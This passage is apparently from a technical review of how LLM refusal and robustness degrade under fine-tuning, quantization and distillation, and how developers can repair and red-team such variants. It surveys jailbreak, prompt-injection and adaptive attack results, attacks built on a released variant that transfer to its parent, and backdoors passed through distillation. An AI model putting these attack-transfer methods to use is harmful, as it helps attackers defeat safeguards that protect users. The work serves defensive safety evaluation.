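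Tan and colleagues found more widespread damage. In most layers of their fine-tuned models, the internal signals for harmful and harmless requests became harder to tell apart, especially when the training data included harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data may mainly weaken the last step towards refusal, while harmful data may also weaken the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that refusal depends on. If so, a model fine-tuned on harmless data should be easier to repair.

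### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to mix safety examples into the task data. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that a few such examples could restore refusal after harmless fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues tested Lisa, a more elaborate version that alternates between task data and safety data. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Lisa lowered the share of Llama-2's answers that were harmful from 40.4% to 11.0%. It added 2.2 hours to a fine-tuning run that otherwise took 14.5 hours on their graphics cards. Safety examples can backfire, as they did when Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma on refusals, so the developer has to test the result.

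A method called PTST needs no extra training. The developer leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and puts them back when the model is in use. In the same test, it lowered harmful answers to 11.5%, almost as far as Lisa did. But the developer cannot rely on it if users can change the prompt.

Other methods restrict how fine-tuning can change the weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes several that compare the chat model with its pretrained version to find the directions that matter for safety, then keep LoRA's changes aligned with those directions. In the test by Tan and colleagues, one such method, SafeLoRA, lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 40.4% to 36.7%.

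**Zeroth-order training** aims to make refusal less fragile in advance. Instead of computing a gradient directly, it runs the model with the weights θ shifted slightly in a random direction v and then in the opposite direction, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss:

$$\hat g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

where f is the loss on safety data and β is the size of the shift. On average, this follows the slope of the loss over a neighbourhood of weights rather than at one point, so it favours models that stay safe when their weights change a little. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that one small enough step narrows the gap between the loss at the current weights and the average loss around them. The proof assumes that ordinary training has already brought the gradient to exactly zero, which real training only approaches.

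Liu, Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then a short zeroth-order stage. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the first stage lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 25.7% to 14.7%, and the second lowered it to 12.3%. With only the weights rounded, the second stage did not change ASR when it updated just the layers that seemed most fragile, but lowered it from 9.0% to 6.7% when it updated all layers. Gains this small could be due to chance in a test with a few hundred prompts. They tested the method against rounding and noise but not against later fine-tuning.

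**Q-realign** repairs the model while quantizing it. Tan and colleagues first train a simple linear classifier on each layer of the original chat model, which learns to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model and adjust its scaling and clipping settings to minimise one of two losses, depending on the request:

$$\text{harmless: }\|Wh-\hat W\hat h\|_2^2,\qquad \text{harmful: }\lambda\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(w^\top\hat h+b)}\right)$$

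W and h are a layer's weights and input signals, the hats mark their quantized versions, w and b belong to the linear classifier, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The first loss preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests. The second pushes harmful requests back to the side of the classifier's boundary where the original model placed them. A classifier score of −2, on the wrong side, adds 2.13λ to the total loss, while a score of +2 adds only 0.13λ.

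At 8 bits, Q-realign lowered Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 40.4% to 7.9% after fine-tuning with 5% harmful data, and from 3.1% to 0.8% after harmless fine-tuning. Its general knowledge score fell by less than a point. With 10% harmful data, the rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. The repair took 1.4 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model on the cards Tan and colleagues used for fine-tuning, or about 40 minutes on a faster consumer card, with 7 gigabytes of memory. They tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. As with CAQ, a developer should check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests.

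In **routed distillation**, Guo, Ma and colleagues start the student from the damaged model and train it to match the original chat model's token probabilities on harmful prompts and the damaged model's on task examples. The loss compares probabilities for the teacher's 50 most likely tokens and treats all other tokens as one group. They call the method on-policy, but their published algorithm trains on stored examples and never has the student generate text.

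The repair method was tested on models fine-tuned to write database queries, with 1,500 harmful examples deliberately added to the data. With the chat template, the attack success rate fell from 62.1% to 2.4% for Llama-2-7B, from 61.6% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.3% to 5.3% for Gemma-2-9B, and the models still wrote queries about as well as before. Without the damaged model as a second teacher, safety improved about as much, but Llama-2's task score fell below its starting point. About 1,500 repair examples and 15 minutes were enough for Llama-2.

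When Guo, Ma and colleagues tested the repaired Llama-2 with a minimal template, its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 19.7%, close to the original Llama-2's 18.6% with the same template. The repair had therefore restored both the original model's refusals and its weakness when the chat template is missing, although the researchers treat the higher ASR as a limit of the repair. The four rival repairs all did worse, with ASRs of 22% to 42%.

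The template used for the repair also matters. When the harmful data used the chat template and the repair data used the minimal one, the attack success rate in the chat template was still 26% after 6,500 repair examples.

| Repair | Damage repaired | Harmful answers, before and after | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTST | Llama-2-7B, 5% harmful data | 40.4% → 11.5% | None |
| Lisa | Same | 40.4% → 11.0% | 2.2 hours |
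| SafeLoRA | Same | 40.4% → 36.7% | Not reported |
| Q-realign | Same | 40.4% → 7.9% | 1.4 hours, including quantization |
| Routed distillation | Llama-2-7B, 1,500 harmful examples | 62.1% → 2.4% | About 15 minutes |
| Zeroth-order training | Llama-3-8B, 4-bit weights and activations | 14.7% → 12.3% | 13% more training time |

The first four rows come from one experiment and are directly comparable. The last two come from work with other data and hardware, so the table does not show that routed distillation beats Q-realign. A developer who plans to quantize anyway has good reason to try Q-realign first. If the variant must stay at full precision and the original model is available, routed distillation is the better-supported choice. Zeroth-order training has the weakest evidence, since most of the improvement in the experiment that tested it came from ordinary safety training.

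### When a variant goes through several steps

Many variants go through more than one step. A company might distill its large model into a small one, fine-tune the small one for customer service and then quantize it for a phone. If each step kept 90% of a classifier's robust accuracy, 73% would remain after all three. But the steps can interact, so a developer cannot predict the total loss just by multiplying or adding the losses measured for each step alone.

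The results of Liu, Wu and colleagues show one such interaction. These are HarmBench ASRs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after their 100 steps of ordinary safety training:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |

Rounding the weights added 10.3 points to the original model's ASR but only 2.3 points after safety training. In this case, the ASR after both steps was 9.0%, lower than the 17.0% predicted by adding their separate effects.

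In Shang and colleagues' work on native safety, two distilled student models looked equally safe until fine-tuning exposed a weakness in one of them.

Neither experiment combined distillation, fine-tuning and quantization. For a variant that goes through all three, a developer can save a copy after each step and test in this order:

1. Test the finished, quantized variant against the parent, using the template and settings that customers will use.
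2. If it is weaker, test the fine-tuned copy from before quantization. If that copy is about as robust as the parent, the loss came from rounding or from its interaction with the earlier steps.
3. If the fine-tuned copy is also weak, test the distilled student from before fine-tuning.
4. Repair the step that caused the loss, repeat the later steps and test the finished variant again.

Testing the final variant first saves work if it passes. Repeating the later steps after a repair is important because rounding can erase a small repair, and further fine-tuning can undo a larger one. If customers will fine-tune the variant themselves, their training is one more step to test.

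## Deciding how much red teaming a variant needs

A full red-teaming campaign on a large model can take weeks, and no developer can repeat it for every variant. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) notes that a company with models on phones and cameras may need thousands of adapted versions but typically validates and debugs only the original. A better plan is to reuse the preparation from the parent's campaign, run quick tests on every variant, and reserve longer testing for variants that fail those tests or differ most from the parent.

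### The argument for relying on the parent

A developer who ships a variant because its parent passed is relying on four premises:

1. Red teamers tested the parent against the attacks that the variant will face.
2. The variant responds to those attacks as the parent does.
3. Attackers get the same access to the variant, and the same safeguards surround it.
4. Making the variant introduced no new failure.

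If all four are true, the variant is about as robust as the parent. Otherwise, the parent's results may not apply.

Many test records fail the first premise because they come from fixed lists of attack prompts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared such lists with attacks that adapt to the defence. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate (ASR), averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Fixed attacks can also rank defences wrongly. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the defence that did better on GPT-OSS-20B under fixed attacks did worse under adaptive ones, with an ASR of 57.4% compared with 37.0% for the other defence.

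A thorough red-teaming record for the parent can also omit attacks that a variant could face. If the parent runs only on a server, outsiders see only its answers, so its red team may never have tried attacks that need the weights. Someone who copies a variant's file from a phone can use those attacks.

For the second premise, developers often rely on similar scores on ordinary tasks. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this approach on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. One 1B Llama model's refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. Quantization is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so a better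 test of ability might have revealed a problem, but it still would not have measured refusal.

Kadadekar then rejected the files that failed direct safety tests:

| Format | Files tested | Rejected | Largest change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| 5-bit and 6-bit | 12 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 4 | 56.8 points |
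| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 5 | 51.4 points |
| 2-bit and 3-bit | 12 | 4 | 16.4 points |

Two 4-bit formats failed almost every time and another usually passed, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide. The formats often run on different software, which may explain part of the difference. Checking the model's refusal direction would not have helped, because it stayed almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ file, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

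An attack can also have opposite effects on the parent and the variant. With Agnihotri and colleagues' optimized text, the 4-bit model began more of its answers with "Sure", while the parent began more of its answers with a refusal. Testing only the parent would have missed the change in the 4-bit model.

Image classifiers show the same problem at 8 bits. Hao and colleagues made variants that were only about two points less accurate than their parents but classified 6% to 8% of images differently. A search for altered images that fooled the variant but not the parent succeeded 92% to 97% of the time. These were ordinary classifiers, which an attacker can fool at any precision, so the result mainly shows that a company cannot check for attacks on the variant by running the same images through the parent.

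The third premise often fails even when the weights barely change. Suppose attacks get a harmful answer from a server model 10% of the time, and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. Attackers then receive one 0.5% of the time. If the company puts the same weights on a phone without the filter, the rate rises to 10%, which is 20 times as high. The company also loses the ability to limit attempts or close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a provider can detect and cut off misuse of its own fine-tuning service, but not misuse of public weights.

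Small models have little protection without those safeguards. Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models, 22 of which answered more than half of the harmful questions when asked plainly. They also tried five defences light enough to run on a phone. Defences that work on the prompt gave inconsistent results. Adversarial training helped against attacks similar to those used in training, but did little against attacks spread over several turns.

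The fourth premise is least safe to assume when the developer has trained the model further. In *SafeGene* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning often raised ASR across five model families, and the fine-tuned models had an average ASR of about 40%. Planted behaviour is a rarer problem. *All-in-One* (2026) built attacks into two models, and the attacks became stronger after compression in all but one tested setting. Mansurov and colleagues hid triggered refusals in teacher models, and these passed to students through token probabilities. A company that controls the parent model and training data can largely rule out planted behaviour, but not accidental damage.

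### The case for testing less

Cost limits red teaming even for specialists. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models and abandoned one family of attacks against the newest because it was too expensive. Cost is a reason not to run a full campaign on every variant, but it doesn't justify skipping testing altogether. Replaying stored prompts takes little work, and Agnihotri's search against the 4-bit model took three hours on four graphics processors.

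Related models share weaknesses, which is another reason to test less. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. For each pair, they measured how similarly the two models represent harmless prompts. They also measured transfer, or how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer. A variant that closely resembles its parent should therefore fail on many of the same prompts.

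A variant may fail on prompts its parent resisted, even if attacks transfer well between them. The measure of transfer that Angell and colleagues used depends on the order of the prompts, not on how many succeed. For example, 1,000 prompts could have the same order of effectiveness against both models, but only the top 50 might succeed against the parent while the top 400 succeed against the variant. The parent's ranking would predict the variant's perfectly, although the variant's attack success rate would be eight times as high.

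The best reason to test less is that a small model may be unable to do much harm. A 3B model might be useless for designing a weapon, even if it never refuses. A developer can check this by having experts assess a copy with its refusals removed. If that copy cannot help, the developer can drop that category from testing. Other harms, such as writing a threatening message or encouraging someone to hurt themselves, need little ability, so even a weak model still needs testing for them. In Wang's tests, attacks succeeded more than half the time for illegal activity and economic harm.

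### What a developer can reuse

Most of the preparation for the parent's campaign is reusable after a check:

| From the parent's campaign | Reuse it? | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes | Who can now obtain the weights, and which filters are missing |
| Harm categories | Yes | Harms from the variant's new uses, and harms beyond its ability |
| Attack library | Yes | The variant's chat template, and whether the prompts are out of date |
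| Judges | Yes | Their accuracy on the variant's own answers |
| Pass mark | No | The variant has to earn its own |

Attack libraries go out of date because developers train against known attacks, so a developer who only replays a library can miss attacks that still work. Franco made 46,956 attempts on Claude Fable 5 with fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates, and only 17 succeeded. A tree search, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 393 of 7,826 harmful requests.

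Red teamers need to recheck the judge for each variant. Franco had five other models review every answer that the first judge flagged, and counted an answer as harmful if at least four agreed. Depending on the model and attack, they confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers. In a small manual sample, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a warning but still gave the harmful content, so reviewers have to read whole answers.

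A passing red-team result does not carry over even between successive versions of a leading model. Franco ran two families of attacks on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, using the same requests and the same panel. The attack success rate rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. Most of the rise came from single persuasive prompts, whose success rate went from 0.42% to 7.63%. Child-safety failures under tree search, however, fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

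Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The successor may also differ from its predecessor far more than a quantized copy differs from its parent. But the weaknesses moved between categories in both directions, and a single score for the older model could not have predicted that. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that each safety card apply to only one release, and that distillation or further fine-tuning require a new evaluation.

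### Why replay gives a lower bound

Replaying the parent's attacks shows some of the variant's weaknesses but cannot show that there are no others. Let x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub> be harmful requests, 𝒜 every attack within an attacker's reach, and 𝒜<sub>P</sub> the attacks in the parent's library. Write J(a, x) = 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request x from the variant, and 0 otherwise. Then

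$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_P}J(a,x_i)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}J(a,x_i)$$

The left side is the share of requests that replay breaks, and the right side is the share that some attack could break. The right side is at least as large because the replayed attacks are among those it counts. A judge that wrongly flags harmless answers can push the measured replay rate above the true rate, so the bound's reliability depends on the judge's accuracy.

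Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how large the gap can be. They made five fine-tuned variants of each of eight chat models and attacked them on 100 harmful requests. In one condition they developed the attacks on the parent and replayed them on the variants. In the other they ran the same kind of search directly on each variant. These are the average success rates for five of the parents:

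| Parent | GCG, replayed | GCG, direct | AutoDAN, replayed | AutoDAN, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemma, 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 28.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 78.6% | 100.0% |

Across all eight parents, the replay rate was 32% to 56% of the direct rate for GCG and 39% to 79% for AutoDAN. An evaluator who only replayed attacks would have missed a large part of what the same method could find.

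The direct searches also missed some attacks. Tan, Wen and colleagues designed an attack to transfer from a parent to its variants. It succeeded 69.6% of the time on the Llama 2 7B variants, more often than either direct search, without access to the variant under attack. A developer should therefore include attacks designed to transfer in the replay, and still search the variant directly.

Quantization gave no protection against this attack. When Tan, Wen and colleagues rounded fine-tuned variants to 8 or 4 bits, the attack's success rate stayed within six points of the 16-bit result for every parent model. Attacks built on a variant's parent usually worked better than attacks built on an unrelated model. If the parent's weights are public, an attacker can prepare the attacks before the variant is released.

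### Attacks that pass from the variant to the parent

A released variant can also put its parent at risk, because someone can develop attacks on the small model in private and then try them on the large one. Distillation makes this easier even when the student is trained only on the teacher's answers to harmless requests. Angell and colleagues tested three teacher-student pairs, each with models from different families, and in all three, attacks developed on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation.

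In a control test, distillation within one family barely changed how similar the models were. Angell and colleagues think this is because small models have often already learned from larger models in their family, or from the same data. If so, a small public model may be a useful stand-in for a larger private one from the same family without further distillation.

*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeatedly distilling an image classifier eventually produces an altered image that fools both student and teacher. The proof assumes that the student matches the teacher almost exactly on all its training images, that the difference between the two models changes at a limited rate near the original image, and that every new student can be fooled by some altered image in that region. Each such image joins the next student's training data. Because the region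 is limited, a new altered image must eventually fall very close to an earlier one. The student has already learned the teacher's output on the earlier image, so the two models must also agree on the new one.

The theorem allows any number of rounds and requires a teacher that returns its probabilities. A single released student doesn't meet these conditions, but it still gives the attacker a head start. A robust student may be more useful to the attacker than a fragile one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studied 36 image models and found that adversarial examples built on adversarially trained models transferred better to other models.

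Before publishing a variant's weights, a developer should therefore try every attack that worked on the variant against the parent, with the parent's filters switched on. If any succeed, the developer should block them on the server before the release. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the model because a developer can update them without retraining it. If the parent's weights are already public, releasing the variant adds much less risk of this kind.

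### A graded test procedure

The developer can test in three stages, with limits chosen before seeing any results:

1. **Replay.** Run the parent's attack library on both models, along with plain harmful requests and harmless tasks in the same jailbreak wrappers. Compare the results prompt by prompt.
2. **Short adaptive search.** Develop new attacks against the exact file that customers will receive, in the software and with the chat template that they will use. Give the parent the same search budget.
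3. **Full campaign.** If a result crosses a limit, bring in people as well as programs, and let them look for kinds of attack that the library does not contain.

For replay, *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping one set of test prompts for every update and adding a fresh set each time. It also suggests tracking the share of prompts whose outcome changes. Applied to a parent and its variant, this is

$$D=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[g_{\text{parent}}(x)\ne g_{\text{variant}}(x)\big]$$

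where g(x) is the type of outcome, such as a refusal, a harmful answer or a muddled one. If D is 1% on the test prompts, the two ASRs on those prompts can differ by at most one point. A larger D is not necessarily bad, since some changes may be improvements, but it identifies the answers that people should read.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses a similar fact to save labelling work. Where two classifiers give the same answer, the new one cannot be worse, so people need to label only the disagreements. With language models, a judge can be wrong about both models at once, so reviewers should start with the prompts on which its verdicts differ, then read a random sample of the rest.

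The limits should apply to each harm category as well as to the average. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) found that an update can look minor on average while completely changing the results in one category. Individual prompts matter too, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) notes that answers to some prompts can get worse even when the average improves.

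A short search is worthwhile because easy successes tend to come early. In Franco's tree search, more than half of the apparent successes against both Fable models came in the first of three steps. Results from such a search don't predict how a variant will fare against other kinds of attack, so the third stage involves people. More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' red-teaming competition, and they succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had failed completely.

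A limit on the variant's difference from its parent determines whether it needs more testing, and a separate limit on its own attack success rate (ASR) determines whether it can be released. A variant as robust as its parent can still exceed the second limit if it ships without the parent's filters.

### What each kind of variant calls for

The recommendations below are judgements based on the evidence, not an established standard, and the law may require more. They assume that the developer made the variant from its own parent model.

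| Variant | Minimum testing | What calls for a full campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | Replay and a search of a few hours | A crossed limit, or wider access than the parent had |
| 4-bit quantization | Replay, a longer search and a check for incoherent answers | The same, or a format that has damaged similar models |
| Fine-tuning | Replay and a longer search, with and without the chat template | The same, or training data that nobody has checked for harmful examples |
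| Distillation | Replay, a longer search and a full campaign | Always, for the first student of its kind |
| Several steps | The most demanding row that applies, on the finished file | As in that row |

8-bit models get lighter testing because none of Kadadekar's four 8-bit files failed. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) also found that adversarial images worked about equally well on 8-bit hardware and on full-precision models. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, AWQ quantization raised the attack success rate even at 8 bits, so replaying attacks is not enough on its own. At 4 bits, the results range from almost no change to a near-total loss of refusal.

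Distilled models get the most red teaming because distillation produces a new network. In *Alteron* (2026), a small pilot with language classifiers, distillation caused more regressions than any other kind of update, while quantization caused only one. A developer who later distils another student with the same data and method could start with the first two stages and run a full campaign only if the new student crosses a limit.

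Adjusting the amount of testing for each variant saves little effort with image classifiers, because AutoAttack runs automatically. A developer can run it on every finished variant and add a test for gradient masking if the variant is quantized.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a company has a 40-billion-parameter assistant that runs on its servers behind filters. The company distils it into a 3-billion-parameter student, fine-tunes the student to summarise messages and draft replies, and quantizes it to 4 bits. This variant will run offline on phones, without the filters. The numbers in this example are invented.

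The company first revises its threat model, because an attacker can now copy the file, use its weights to develop attacks, leave out the chat template and try as often as they like. The team then plans to replay 1,800 prompts on each model, run an adaptive search with 40 tries on each of 200 severe requests, and keep 60 person-days in reserve for a full campaign.

The release limit also uses the 200 severe requests, which cover four categories, including self-harm. A request counts as broken if any attack produces an answer that people confirm is harmful. The company stops the release if five or more requests are broken, because it wants to be 95% confident that the true rate on such requests is below 5%. With four broken requests out of 200, the upper bound at that confidence level is 4.5%, and with five it is 5.2%.

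The replay gives these results:

| Replay test | Parent | Phone variant | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 attack prompts, harmful answers | 36 (3.0%) | 45 (3.8%) | 2 points |
| The 100 of these about self-harm | 1 (1%) | 15 (15%) | 5 points |
| 300 plain harmful requests, harmful answers | 3 (1%) | 27 (9%) | 3 points |
| 300 harmless tasks in jailbreak wrappers, completed | 291 (97%) | 216 (72%) | 10 points |

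The overall ASR rises by less than a percentage point, which would have passed on its own, but the other three results cross their limits. The variant refuses fewer plain requests. It also often fails to follow long prompts, so the first row probably understates the damage.

The team then runs the adaptive search on the phone file in the phone's software. A judge flags answers to 38 of the 200 severe requests and human reviewers confirm 31, so the team stops the release. The same search succeeds against the parent on six requests, so the parent would also exceed the phone limit. The parent is acceptable on the server only because the filters there block most of those answers.

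To find the cause, the team attacks the copies saved after each step. It breaks the distilled student on 9 requests and the fine-tuned copy on 27, compared with 31 for the finished file. Fine-tuning caused most of the failures, but the distilled student was already over the limit. The company therefore adds attack prompts to the distillation data and refusals to the fine-tuning data, then repeats all three steps.

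The new file passes every replay limit and still answers 95% of ordinary harmless requests. On 200 new severe requests, the adaptive search succeeds on three. That is within the release limit, but this is the company's first student of its kind, so six people spend two weeks on a full campaign. They find a multi-turn attack that succeeds on 11 of the 200 requests, 10 of which the search had missed. That brings the total to 13, so the company stops the release again.

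The team also tries these attacks on the parent, which gives harmful answers to five of the 13 requests. The server's filters block four of the five, and the company updates the filters to catch the fifth before it releases any phone file.

The company decides not to release the variant and keeps the feature on its servers for now. It will add multi-turn attacks to the training data and test the next file on another new set of 200 severe requests. That file can ship only if it meets the replay limits and the adaptive search and a new campaign together succeed on no more than four of those requests.

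## What developers and laws require for derived models

OpenAI and Anthropic now run prompt-injection tests directly on their small models, but Anthropic still draws some conclusions about dangerous abilities from a larger model. Frontier-model rules in the EU, California and New York depend mainly on how much computation went into training, so a small distilled model can fall outside them even if it is easy to jailbreak.

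### Tests on small siblings

A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests when it releases a model. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI focused on two main models and put its evaluations of the others in an appendix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead lists prompt-injection scores side by side for Sol (the flagship model), Terra (a lower-cost option) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest).

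A small model in such a family is not necessarily a variant of the large one. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained those two models with "similar methods" to those used for the larger GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic (2026) pretrained its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on data that included synthetic text from other models. Neither description establishes that the company distilled its small model from the larger one in the same family. The scores therefore show how robust small commercial models are, but not how much of a larger model's robustness survives distillation.

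For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first used known attacks that hide instructions in tool output, and later added GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained to discover new ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. The table reverses these rates so that higher is better in every row.

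| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, connectors | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Known attacks, search and function calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 96.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |

Luna did worst against the known attacks and best against GPT-Red, so a developer could not have predicted the result of one test from the other. The gaps are small, and without knowing the number of attacks, it is hard to tell which are due to chance. Luna may also have done best against GPT-Red partly because it is less capable, since an attack succeeds only if the hijacked agent can carry out the attacker's task.

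In the next generation, the smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, resisted both direct and indirect injections less well than GPT-6 Sol. 鲍's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and Luna 99.79%, while Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and Luna 95.80%. Luna failed roughly 20 times as often as Sol against direct attacks and one and a half times as often against indirect ones. Both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, whatever the attacker's budget.

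OpenAI still runs some tests only on the largest model. For GPT-5.6, it replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would give disallowed answers, but only for Sol. It released GPT-6.1 Terra with an addendum to Astra's card instead of a full card, but the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has its own sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection rather than relying on Astra's results.

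Anthropic's results show most clearly why a small model needs its own tests. The injection test in the first row below comes from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes. All three rows give results for the models without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
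| Refuses harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Refuses harmful computer tasks | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |

Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful requests about as often as the much larger Opus 5.5. It refused two more of the 61 coding requests and three or four more of the 112 computer tasks. But prompt injection succeeds against it seven times as often. Someone who compared only refusals would conclude that the two models were equally safe.

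Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time. In a second test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 54 coding and computer scenarios, and fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded. The number of attempts does not easily explain the difference between these results, because a 24.4% chance over 15 attempts requires an average success rate of at least 1.8% per attempt, more than 18 times the rate in the second test.

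A likely reason is that Gray Swan had trained the second attacker against previous Claude models. It succeeded on 58% of coding attempts against the earlier Haiku 4.5. Against Haiku 5.5, the test was closer to replaying old attacks than to searching adaptively for new ones, so its result is a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons within a model family. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found differences that make a quick comparison misleading. For example, Google splits the information on its Gemini 3 models between a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework.

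### Conclusions carried over from a larger model

The companies' safety frameworks mainly address what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a secure network. The companies sort models by capability, and the results they carry over from one model to another are capability results.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did not cross its higher threshold for automating AI research. Haiku 5.5 is much less capable, so Anthropic reached the same conclusion for it. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 and skipped the studies with human experts and participants, because the model was not at the frontier.

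This reasoning holds for most abilities, with exceptions. For example, Haiku 5.5 did better than two larger models on the part of a biology test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The reasoning fails for robustness because, as the injection results show, a less capable model can also be easier to attack.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* called the model the company's safest yet by one metric, its overall rate of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment. Anthropic also released it under a lighter safety standard than larger Claude models because it posed only limited risks of helping with weapons. Neither finding was about prompt injection, to which Haiku 4.5 later proved highly vulnerable.

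Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 applies a similar test and reports that the model does not advance the company's "capability frontier" beyond its larger models. Anthropic still assessed Sonnet 5's overall risk in several areas. A quantized copy would almost never advance that frontier, so a framework that requires deeper evaluation only when capability rises would miss a copy that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

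OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also classifies models by capability level. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology. In the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts Astra at the top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", and Sol and Luna at "High". Sol scored 82.6% and Luna 44.7% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive security skills, so models at the same level can differ greatly in ability.

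Safeguards can also differ between models in the same family. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI serves Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, which read the model's internal signals and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The card does not list Luna as having them. Anthropic gives Haiku 5.5 the weapons filters it built for Opus 5 instead of the broader ones it uses for Opus 5.5. Lighter filters make sense where a model's limited ability already limits the harm, but that reasoning does not apply to a browsing agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions to forward someone's private messages.

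### The EU's "similarly safe" clause

European law explicitly allows a developer to carry over safety results. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

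The Code requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the full process. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it has few specific duties left for those two models.

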